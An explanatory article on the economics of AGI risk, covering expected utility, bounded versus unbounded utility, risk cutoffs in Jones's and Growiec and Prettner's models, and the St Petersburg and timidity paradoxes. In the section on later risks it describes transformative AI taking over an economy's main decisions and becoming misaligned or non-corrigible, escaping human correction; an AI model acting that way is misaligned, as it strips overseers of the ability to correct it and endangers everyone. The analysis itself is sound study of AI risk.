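# Risk aversion, bounded utility and the value of the prize in an AGI race

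## Expected utility, risk aversion and the prize in an AGI race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match or surpass people at essentially all intellectual work. In an AGI race, companies or states compete to build it first. The winner may gain enormous wealth, a much longer life or lasting power over its rivals. But an AGI that its makers cannot control may kill everyone, including the winner, and racing can make that more likely because a team that stops to test its system falls behind. The contestants know about the danger. In 2023 the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the entrepreneur Elon Musk have both put the probability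 at 10% or more.

How much of this risk a contestant should accept depends on how much better the prize is than what the contestant already has, compared with how much worse the catastrophe is. Economists and philosophers measure both differences with expected utility theory.

### Three outcomes

In the simplest description of the race, each contestant faces three outcomes: it wins, a rival wins, or a catastrophe strikes everybody. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal version, in which teams can gain speed by skimping on safety. A team gets a utility of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds first, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

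*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) instead assigns −1 to catastrophe, 0 to losing to a rival and π to winning. This scale and the enmity scale describe the same contestant when they give the same prize ratio (R), which is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between losing and catastrophe. For example, an enmity of 0.5 and a π of 1 both put losing exactly halfway between catastrophe and winning.

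People disagree widely about how much utility to assign to losing the race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) gives the second mover a payoff of about zero, on the grounds that the first to reach AGI would dominate the loser militarily and economically. A reader commenting on the 2026 essay argued that a rival is unlikely to wipe out the loser completely, and that if the two sides share many values, most of what the loser cares about would survive. This view seems to fit two companies in one country better than two hostile states.

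### Expected utility

A utility function gives each outcome a number. To find the expected utility of a gamble, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Expected utility theory holds that a rational person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, where the utilities come from the person's own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can measure how much this person likes Bangkok by offering a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, and adjusting the odds until the person is indifferent. If that happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

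The ends of the scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff has 5, Bangkok gets 4. Nobody's choices change if we multiply every utility by the same positive number or add the same constant to all of them, so a utility of a million means nothing on its own.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. One of these conditions, Continuity, matters a great deal when the bad outcome is death, because it implies that no outcome is so terrible that a person would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its probability. Many people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, despite a tiny chance of being killed, even though they reject Continuity when they hear it and say they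 would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts infinite or unbounded value and risk aversion among the four main challenges to expected utility theory.

### Concave utility, bounded utility and prudence

Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, began an experiment with 658 German schoolchildren by offering each a choice between 70 taler (play money exchangeable for euros) for certain and an even chance of 140 taler or nothing. Both options are worth 70 taler on average. Suppose a pupil's utility is the square root of the winnings. The certain 70 taler then has a utility of 8.4. The gamble has an expected utility of half of √140, or 5.9, the same as 35 taler for certain. This pupil takes the certain 70 taler, and would switch to the gamble only if the chance of winning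 140 taler rose to about 71%.

Such a pupil is risk averse because the square root function is *concave*. It rises more slowly as the sum grows, so the second 70 taler adds less utility than the first. More generally, *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) proves that utility is strictly concave if and only if, for every gamble between a gain and a loss, the person demands a better chance of winning than would make the gamble break even on average.

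A concave utility function can still rise without limit. With square-root utility, a 10% chance of a prize beats 70 certain taler once the prize exceeds 7,000 taler, and for any smaller chance, a large enough prize would also beat them. *Bounded* utility never exceeds a fixed ceiling. For example, the function 1 − exp(−0.01x) has a ceiling of 1. Under this function, 70 taler has a utility of 0.503, while a 50% chance of any sum, even a trillion taler, has an expected utility of at most 0.5, so a pupil with this function keeps the 70 taler.

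The economics of AI risk mostly uses two families of utility functions: constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), with curvature parameter γ, and constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with curvature parameter α.

| Function | Formula | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | u(c) = c | none |
| CRRA, γ between 0 and 1 | u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) | none |
| CRRA, γ = 1 | u(c) = ū + log c | none |
| CRRA, γ above 1 | u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) | ū |
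| CARA, α above 0 | u(x) = 1 − exp(−αx) | 1 |

CRRA and CARA are named for what stays constant as a person gets richer. Under CRRA, it is their attitude to proportional gambles, so someone who refuses an even chance of doubling or halving their consumption refuses it at every income. Under CARA, their attitude to gambles over fixed sums stays the same, so existing wealth makes no difference to the choice. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a study of how to train AI agents to be cautious, adopts CARA partly because a trainer can then score a choice without knowing what else the agent owns, and partly because CARA utility has a ceiling.

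The constant ū in the CRRA formula has no effect on choices between amounts of money, but it matters once death is a possible outcome. When γ exceeds 1, the term c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) is negative at every level of consumption, so without a constant, and with death at zero, dying would count as better than any life. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), an economic model of households exposed to AI, deliberately keeps this implication because it biases the model against a household veto of AI, which makes the finding that households may want one conservative. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, instead adds a positive ū large enough to make life worth living. With γ = 2 and today's consumption counted as 1, he sets ū at 7 so that life today has a utility of 6, a figure he infers from what Americans will pay to avoid a risk of death.

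Both families also imply *prudence*. A risk-averse person's utility function has a negative second derivative. If the person is also prudent, the third derivative is positive, so marginal utility, the value of one more unit of wealth, falls as wealth rises, but at a slowing rate. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger (2005), in *Putting Risk in its Proper Place*, describe prudence without calculus. Suppose a person has an even chance of keeping all their wealth or losing part of it. They must also accept a second gamble whose average payoff is zero, but they can choose which of the two outcomes to attach it to. A prudent person attaches it to the better outcome. With CRRA utility and γ = 2, for instance, a coin flip to win or lose 20 reduces expected utility about nine times as much at a wealth of 50 as at 100. Prudent people also save more when their future income becomes uncertain. Prudence appears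 to be common. Schneider and Sutter's pupils were on the whole both risk averse and prudent, as were adults in earlier studies.

### The risk cutoff

Now take a single decision-maker with no rivals, who can either keep the status quo or launch an AGI. The launch succeeds with probability 1 − δ and ends in catastrophe with probability δ. Launching is at least as good as refusing when

(1 − δ) × u(success) + δ × u(catastrophe) ≥ u(status quo).

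Solving for δ gives the highest acceptable risk, the *risk cutoff*:

δ* = [u(success) − u(status quo)] / [u(success) − u(catastrophe)].

The same rule applies in the holiday lottery, where a person who places Bangkok three quarters of the way up the scale will give it up for a chance of Cardiff only if the risk of Amsterdam is at most one quarter. The cutoff is often easier to think about as odds. These odds, δ*/(1 − δ*), equal the gain from success divided by the loss from catastrophe, both measured from the status quo. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good, the cutoff is 10%, which is also an example in the 2026 essay.

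Suppose success multiplies consumption by 1,000 and catastrophe has a utility of zero. With linear utility, the status quo is worth 1 and success 1,000, so the cutoff is 999/1,000, or 99.9%. With Jones's bounded function, 7 − 1/c, the status quo is worth 6 and success 6.999, so the cutoff is 0.999/6.999, or about 14%. The table adds other prizes and a logarithmic function that, like Jones's, gives the status quo a utility of 6.

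| Success multiplies consumption by | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 90% | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| any amount, in the limit | 100% | 100% | 14.3% |

In the bounded column, doubling consumption justifies more than half the risk that unlimited wealth would. Someone with this utility function who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would launch only if success at least tripled consumption, and someone who put it at 15% would not launch for any amount of wealth.

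The linear column is so high almost entirely because of curvature. The linear function also gives life today a utility of 1 where the others give it 6, but that explains very little of the difference. If we add 5 to the linear function, so that life today is worth 6 there too, the cutoff for the thousandfold prize falls only from 99.9% to 99.4%.

Even if the prize is astronomical, we therefore can't tell how much risk is acceptable without specifying a utility function. Under expected utility theory, an astronomical sum of money can be worth a sixth more than life today or a thousand times more, depending on that function. Whether it is reasonable for anyone's utility to have a ceiling is a separate question.

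The formula also works in reverse, to infer how much a person values the prize from the highest risk they would accept. Polborn recounts how physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled first thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance of ending mankind. Polborn interprets this as giving the prize no value, but it could equally be a rejection of Continuity, in which case no utility function fits. Compton later said that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. That cutoff implies that he valued the gain from having the bomb at about three millionths of the loss of the world. Polborn thinks nobody could have known the risk so precisely, and suggests that a realistic estimate might have been 1%. At that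 risk, going ahead makes sense only if the gain is worth at least 1/99 of the loss.

The cutoff also depends on the alternative to taking the gamble. The figures in the table assume that consumption would otherwise stay where it is. If ordinary economic growth would make people richer anyway, refusing is worth more and the cutoff is lower. In a race the alternative changes again, because if one contestant holds back, a rival may take the gamble instead.

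### Money, years of life and numbers of people

In a comment on the 2026 essay, one reader suggested that winning could outweigh doom because the winner might command the resources of the whole reachable universe. The same reader added a more personal prize, since fast progress could decide whether an individual dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Both prizes are huge, but one is measured in resources and the other in years of life, and a person's utility may be sharply curved in one and nearly linear in the other.

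In Jones's model, social welfare is the number of people multiplied by the utility each gets from consumption, added up over time with some discount for the future. The bounded function applies only to consumption, not to the number of people or years. Suppose success leaves consumption unchanged but doubles the years each person has left, from 40 to 80. Without discounting, total utility doubles and the cutoff is 50%, compared with 14% for unlimited wealth. If success instead resulted in a thousand times as many people, each living as people do today, the cutoff would return to 99.9%, even though the utility of consumption is still bounded.

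Jones points out that in his simplest model the number of people doesn't affect the decision, because it multiplies the gains and the losses alike. Billions of future people who would exist under the status quo also stand to lose from catastrophe as well as gain from success. A larger population raises the cutoff only if success adds people who would otherwise never live, and only for someone who counts creating them as a benefit.

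In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist. He measures their prize in quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by how good they are), and some of his models make utility concave in those years, so that a person's second century adds less than the first. If utility grows with the square root of the years remaining, the highest risk of immediate death worth accepting for a chance to go from 40 remaining years to 80 is 29%, compared with 50% if utility is linear.

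## How much extinction risk economic gains can justify

The cutoffs in the previous section assume that AI multiplies consumption in a single step. Jones, an economist at Stanford, instead begins his 2023 working paper by asking how long people should keep an advanced AI running if each year of use raises everyone's consumption by about 10% but also brings a 1% chance that the AI kills everyone. For comparison, Americans' consumption has grown by an average of 2% a year over the past 150 years.

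### The stopping rule

Jones gives the decision to a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who maximises the total utility of the population. If the planner runs the AI for T years, consumption per person rises from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is now a yearly hazard and not a one-time probability. To keep the problem simple, Jones makes all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which consumption stays constant forever. Death has a utility of zero, so expected welfare is

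e^(−δT) × N × u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ,

where N is the number of people and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts future utility. Neither affects the best choice of T.

Running the AI slightly longer adds utility at the rate g × c × u′(c) through growth, and loses it at the rate δ × u(c) through the risk of extinction. The planner stops when the two are equal. Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

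v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts by valuing the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, a figure implied by Americans' choices. That is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times annual consumption per person, which he puts at $40,000. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly extinction risk, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six.

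| γ | Consumption multiplies by | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

A planner with logarithmic utility accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in exchange for a 55-fold rise in consumption. For comparison, US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. A more risk-averse planner, with γ = 2, stops taking the risk after four and a half years.

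If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth six years of consumption, so the planner never switches the AI on. The planner does so only if the yearly risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%. The curvature γ doesn't affect this threshold, because Jones sets the constant ū separately for each γ so that a year of life today is always worth six years of consumption. Curvature only affects how long the planner keeps the AI running.

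### Why rich and poor people should disagree

If c is consumption relative to today's US average, the value of a year of life is 6 + log c under logarithmic utility, 7c − 1 when γ = 2, and 6.5c² − 0.5 when γ = 3. Raising that value from 6 to 10 requires multiplying consumption by e⁴, or about 55, under logarithmic utility, but only by 11/7, or about 1.57, when γ = 2.

The difference comes from how much utility another 10% of consumption adds for someone who is already rich. Under logarithmic utility, it adds the same amount at every income, so the value of life rises only because life gets somewhat better. When γ exceeds 1, it adds less and less as income rises, so richer people gain less from growth while having at least as much to lose.

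Jones concludes that people with low consumption should be more willing to gamble than people with high consumption. Under the stopping rule, if everyone has γ = 2 and the yearly risk is 1%, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would run the AI for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11%. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of consumption and would never start. They would disagree much less under logarithmic utility, choosing 47 and 33 years.

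These functions fit what Americans will pay for safety, but they seem a poor guide to what risks the world's poorest people would accept. With γ = 2, utility is negative below a seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and with γ = 3 it is negative below about $11,000. Jones puts US living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries, so his bounded functions, taken literally, imply that typical people there would be better off dead.

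### One gamble for infinite consumption

In Jones's second model, the planner chooses once between launching the AI and never using it. The extinction risk comes at launch, and growth then happens over time. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year. With AI, it grows at 10% or becomes infinite immediately, which Jones calls a singularity. He also considers AI that lengthens lives, which raises the cutoffs a lot. The effective discount rate r is 2% a year, half from the yearly risk of dying and half from impatience, net of births.

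When γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. A constant 7 a year, discounted at 2%, is worth 7/0.02 = 350. We then subtract the discounted value of the shortfall, 1/c. Without AI, the shortfall shrinks by 2% a year as people get richer, so its total is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, which leaves welfare of 325. With 10% growth, the shortfall totals only 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, so welfare is 341.7. With infinite consumption, there is no shortfall and welfare is 350. Since catastrophe has a utility of zero, the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9% for 10% growth and 1 − 325/350 = 7.1% for infinite consumption.

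For any γ above 1, the cutoff for a singularity is

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v(c₀)) × r/(r + (γ − 1)g₀),

where g₀ is growth without AI. With γ = 2 the first factor is 1/7, the 14.3% cutoff from the previous section, and the second is 1/2, which accounts for ordinary growth. With γ = 3 the factors are 1/13 and 1/3, which gives 2.6%.

| γ | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
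| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

For γ at or below 1, infinite consumption brings infinite utility and the cutoff is 100%, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to favour a γ above 1. With γ = 2, 10% growth delivers two thirds of the welfare gain from infinite consumption. In an interview with Stanford GSB Insights (2024), Jones went a little further and called 10% growth "just as good as a singularity".

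The figures above come from the working paper, and Jones seems to have changed the second model before the journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Houlden (2024) reports in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* that the planner in the later version can discount the welfare of future generations at a different rate from the one people apply to their own lives. Jones's July 2025 slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, which summarise the journal article, keep the 33% cutoff for logarithmic utility but give "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3, where the working paper has 4.9% and 1.9%. The published cutoffs for γ = 2 are therefore probably lower than those in the table.

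### Risks that arrive later

In Jones's second model, all the danger comes at launch. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider AI that kills everyone decades later. They study "transformative AI", which could do every economically valuable task better than people. They assume that growth can explode only if such AI takes over the main decisions in the economy, because slow human decision-makers would otherwise limit growth. The planner therefore chooses between 1.75% growth with no risk from AI and growth of perhaps 30% after a takeover that may end in extinction.

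Extinction can come about in two ways. The AI may be misaligned from the start, meaning that its goals conflict with human survival. Or its goals may be good at first but go wrong later, when people can no longer correct them. Growiec and Prettner call an AI of the second kind non-corrigible. The total probability of doom is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄,

where p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that it is misaligned and p₄ that it is non-corrigible. Setting all four at 50% gives 19%. Growiec and Prettner offer such numbers only as illustrations, and ask how much risk a planner should accept. The table gives their answers for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

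| γ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | If extinction is certain, earliest acceptable date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything below 100% | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

The planner can prefer an AI that is certain to kill everyone eventually, because discounting makes the distant loss small compared with the early gains. If a non-corrigible AI would kill everyone after 50 years and γ is 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the planner accepts at most a 1.2% chance of non-corrigibility, on top of a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction. If the yearly hazard instead rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner rejects AI unless the link between hazard and consumption is extremely weak.

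Much of the drop from 45% to 0.28% comes from how Growiec and Prettner set the value of life. They set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption and derive the value of life from that. Their cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, apparently because they measure annual consumption in dollars and set subsistence at one dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption when γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 when γ = 2, compared with Jones's figure of six. With Jones's figure and their growth and discount rates, the cutoff for immediate extinction is about 59% when γ = 1, 16% when γ = 1.5 and 8% when γ = 2. Bounded utility still lowers the acceptable risk a lot, but a planner who valued life as Americans do would not require AI to be almost perfectly safe.

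Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to remove the risk altogether, as a share of consumption given up every year forever. When γ exceeds 1, the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost everything, so they report figures only for logarithmic utility. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would pay:

- 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction
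- 92% to avoid certain extinction after 100 years
- 25% to remove a 1% risk of immediate misalignment and a 1% risk of non-corrigibility that would prove fatal after 50 years.

These shares are less extreme than they sound. An economy growing at 30% a year grows eightfold in about seven years, so someone who gives up 87.5% of consumption forever always consumes what they would otherwise have consumed about seven years earlier. The shares also depend much less on the value of life than the cutoffs do. With Jones's value of six, the 87.5% becomes about 80%.

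Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, citing an estimate that it spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. But a high willingness to pay for complete safety does not determine how much to spend when money can remove only part of the risk.

### What to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build the AI and considers how effectively spending can reduce the risk. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to cut back their economic activity at a cost of nearly 4% of GDP. He uses this example to show that people gave up a great deal to reduce a risk that may be smaller than the one from AI, without arguing that 4% was the right amount. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death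 is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person.

In the model, the best share of GDP to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests at least 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, and values the rest of an average American's life at 180 years of consumption. Multiplying these three numbers gives 1.8%.

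His full calculation assumes a 1% risk of extinction that strikes once, at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk. These figures ignore future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best share from 15.8% to 29.5%.

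Jones then ran 10 million simulations with the inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of them, mostly because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. At his baseline values, the planner should spend nothing only if spending were less than a third as effective as he assumes.

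The curvature of the utility function matters much less for deciding whether to spend 1% of GDP on safety than for deciding whether to launch. The spending trades a small loss of consumption for a small reduction in the risk of death, and Americans' own choices show roughly how they value one against the other. The answer therefore depends little on the shape of the utility function at enormous levels of wealth.

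The weakest input is effectiveness, for which Jones has no data. In his March 2025 paper, he reached 1.8% with an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. In the July slides, he assumed ten times the effectiveness and a tenth of the risk, and got the same 1.8%. In a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), he proposes a more modest $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of US GDP, which he considers easy to justify. That seems right to us only if there are enough safety projects where the money would make a difference.

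### Invented risk rates

Jones describes his yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up". His planner refuses to start once the yearly risk reaches 1.7%, so the contrast between running the AI for 40 years at 1% and not at all at 2% depends on a guess. It also depends on the value of life. In his 2025 paper Jones puts US consumption per person at $56,000 rather than $40,000, which makes a year of life, valued at $250,000, worth about 4.5 years of consumption. That raises the cutoff for starting to 2.2%. At a yearly risk of 2%, a planner with logarithmic utility would then run the AI for five years and accept a total risk of almost 10%, instead of shutting it down immediately. The cutoff for a singularity with γ = 2 would rise from 7.1% to 9.1%.

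The one-time model is more useful because it gives a cutoff that people can compare with their own estimate of the risk. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. By the working paper's cutoffs, a planner with γ = 2 who believed the risk was 5% would launch AI in return for infinite consumption but would narrowly refuse in return for 10% growth. A planner who believed the risk was 10%, or who had γ = 3, would refuse both.

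### One planner for everyone

No such planner exists, and the people who decide whether to launch run companies or governments. Jones notes that AI labs do not take into account the risks they impose on everyone else, and he raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to subsidise safety work. Growiec and Prettner add that these few decision-makers seem unusually willing to take existential risks, judging by their public appearances and careers. They suggest that the results for γ at or below 1 partly describe what happens when such people choose for everybody. If they are right, these decision-makers could accept a 45% risk on everyone's behalf, even though most people would refuse a far smaller one.

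The planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give one reason for this view. People can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but having children doesn't hedge against extinction. A value of life inferred from what individuals pay for their own safety would therefore understate what they stand to lose from extinction.

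### What happens without the launch

In Jones's first model, growth stops when the AI is off. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year. If utility is nearly logarithmic, growth under AI is 10% and the yearly extinction risk is 1%, the planner then runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37. If γ is 2 or 3, the planner never switches it on.

The second model includes ordinary growth but treats the launch as a single decision. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) warns that a society which faced such gambles repeatedly, and judged each by a rule that sets no limit on the value of a larger population, would eventually destroy itself. When consumption is the only gain and utility is bounded, the combined risk is limited, because each gamble the planner accepts must leave expected welfare at least as high as before. With γ = 2, welfare can't exceed 350, so the combined risk can't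 exceed 7.1%, however many gambles the planner takes.

A more serious problem is that, in the model, refusing to launch means never launching, whereas real developers could wait and launch a safer AI later. Suppose γ = 2, consumption becomes infinite and the risk is 5%, which is below the cutoff. Launching now has an expected welfare of 332.5, compared with 325 for never launching. But waiting a year is better than launching now if it cuts the risk to 4.8%, and waiting ten years is better if it cuts the risk to 3.2%. People lose little by waiting because, with bounded utility, they already have most of what consumption can give them. A risk below Jones's cutoff therefore justifies launching only if waiting would not reduce it enough. Jones accepts this, and says that calculations like his apply once further delay can no longer make the AI safer.

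## Whether the value of the prize has an upper limit

Jones's planner accepts at most a 7.1% risk of extinction in return for infinite consumption if utility has a ceiling (γ = 2), but any risk short of certainty if it has none (γ = 1). Growiec and Prettner likewise find that only unbounded utility can reverse their planner's reluctance to build transformative AI. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on whether it is reasonable for utility to have a ceiling, and philosophers have found serious problems with both answers.

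### The St Petersburg gamble

The best-known argument for a ceiling starts from a coin game. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each extra toss halves the probability and doubles the payout, so the average payout is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. Someone with linear utility would give up everything they own to play once, although three games in four pay $4 or less.

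Concave utility solves this version of the problem. Suppose the game multiplies the player's consumption by 2, 4, 8 and so on, instead of paying dollars. With the logarithmic function 6 + log c, playing is only as good as quadrupling consumption for certain. But if the casino raises the multipliers to e², e⁴, e⁸ and so on, their logarithms double with each toss, and the expected utility is infinite again. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) notes that economists have known since at least 1934 that such a game exists for every utility function without an upper limit. With Jones's bounded function, 7 − 1/c, the original game is as good as tripling consumption for certain, and no game can have an expected utility above 7.

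Infinite expected utility leads to contradictory choices. Whatever a player wins from one play of the game, B, the amount is finite, so the player would swap it for a fresh play, A. But A cannot be better than B, because they are the same game. This violates the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is better than every outcome the other could have.

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem doesn't depend on expected utility theory. They call a person *reckless* if that person would give up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. Reckless people must abandon either the principle above or the even more compelling principle that one gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. Under expected utility theory, being reckless is the same as having utility with no upper limit. Russell's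 *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) defines a similar view that also covers bad outcomes, on which a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse than any given bad outcome.

Reckless people will also give up a certain finite prize for a tiny chance of an infinite one. If they prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite lifespan to a hundred years for certain, they must also prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of living forever to the hundred years. Jones's planner with γ = 1 treats infinite consumption the same way.

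Physical limits on the prize make very little difference to the race. A defender of unbounded utility could answer that real prizes are finite because the universe contains limited matter and energy. But suppose success multiplies consumption by 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Under the logarithmic function, success is worth 190, compared with 6 for life today, and the risk cutoff is 97%.

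### What a ceiling costs

Beckstead and Thomas tell a story about a dying person who receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers a hundred years at 99.8%, and keeps multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them, the ticket would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a chance of working below one in 10²¹, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

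To avoid this result, the person must either refuse at least one trade or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas call people *timid* if they sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Under expected utility theory, being timid is the same as having a utility function with an upper limit. For example, someone who assigns x extra years a utility of x/(x + 100), which never reaches 1, accepts the first five trades and refuses the sixth, keeping a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years instead of taking a 99.4% chance of a million.

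Timid people make stranger choices in other cases, though stopping there may seem sensible. Suppose ten billion happy years would bring someone extremely close to their ceiling, and a fair coin decides whether they get those years or an hour of misery. They can raise the good outcome to 10⁸⁰ happy years by accepting one more second of misery in the bad one. If ten billion years would bring them close enough to the ceiling, they refuse.

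This drawback seems the most relevant to an AGI race, where the probabilities people discuss are much closer to a coin toss than to one in 10²¹. But the example is about years of happy life, and a similar refusal looks much more reasonable when the prize is money. With Jones's bounded function, someone who already consumes a thousand times today's average would refuse unlimited wealth if the risk of death were above about one in 7,000, which few people would find absurd.

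Timidity also has serious drawbacks when the good in question is other people's lives. Suppose a lottery has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. We then change it so that 99 out of every 100 winning cases save ten times as many people and the remaining case saves one fewer. This is surely an improvement. After we make the same change to the same cases a thousand times, the lottery has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person may have to say that the final lottery is no better than the original, and so must deny that at least one of the changes was an improvement.

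If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole world, the importance of helping people here depends on what happens elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas object that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could not be trivial merely because distant galaxies had a wonderful history. They add that a ceiling doesn't even prevent people from betting on very unlikely outcomes. Suppose historians in a utopia are almost certain that the past was good too. If they are right, the world is already near its ceiling and further benefits add almost nothing. So it may be better to help a few people in the unlikely event that the historians are wrong than to help everybody if they are right.

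Ignoring very small probabilities would avoid recklessness without putting a ceiling on utility, but it requires an arbitrary threshold. Someone who adopts one must prefer creating a single life with a probability just above the threshold to creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. The rule also has little effect on the race, because a contestant with linear utility who is offered a thousandfold rise in consumption will launch with a success probability of about 0.1%, which is far too high to count as negligible.

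### One person's ceiling and the world's

The claim that wealth can improve one person's life only up to a limit avoids the objection about distant galaxies, and everyday experience gives it some support. Bostrom (2003) observed in *Astronomical Waste* that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. He was much less sure that longer life and greater mental powers lose their value in the same way. A limit on the value of the whole future is harder to defend, because saving a life does not seem to matter less when many other people are already living well.

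Someone can accept a limit on the value of one life without accepting a limit on the total value of an outcome. Total utilitarians, who judge an outcome by the sum of everyone's well-being, can hold that no amount of wealth makes one life worth more than 7 and still count two such lives as worth 14. So a thousandfold rise in population could justify a 99.9% risk even if utility over consumption is bounded, which might suggest that total utilitarians should hurry.

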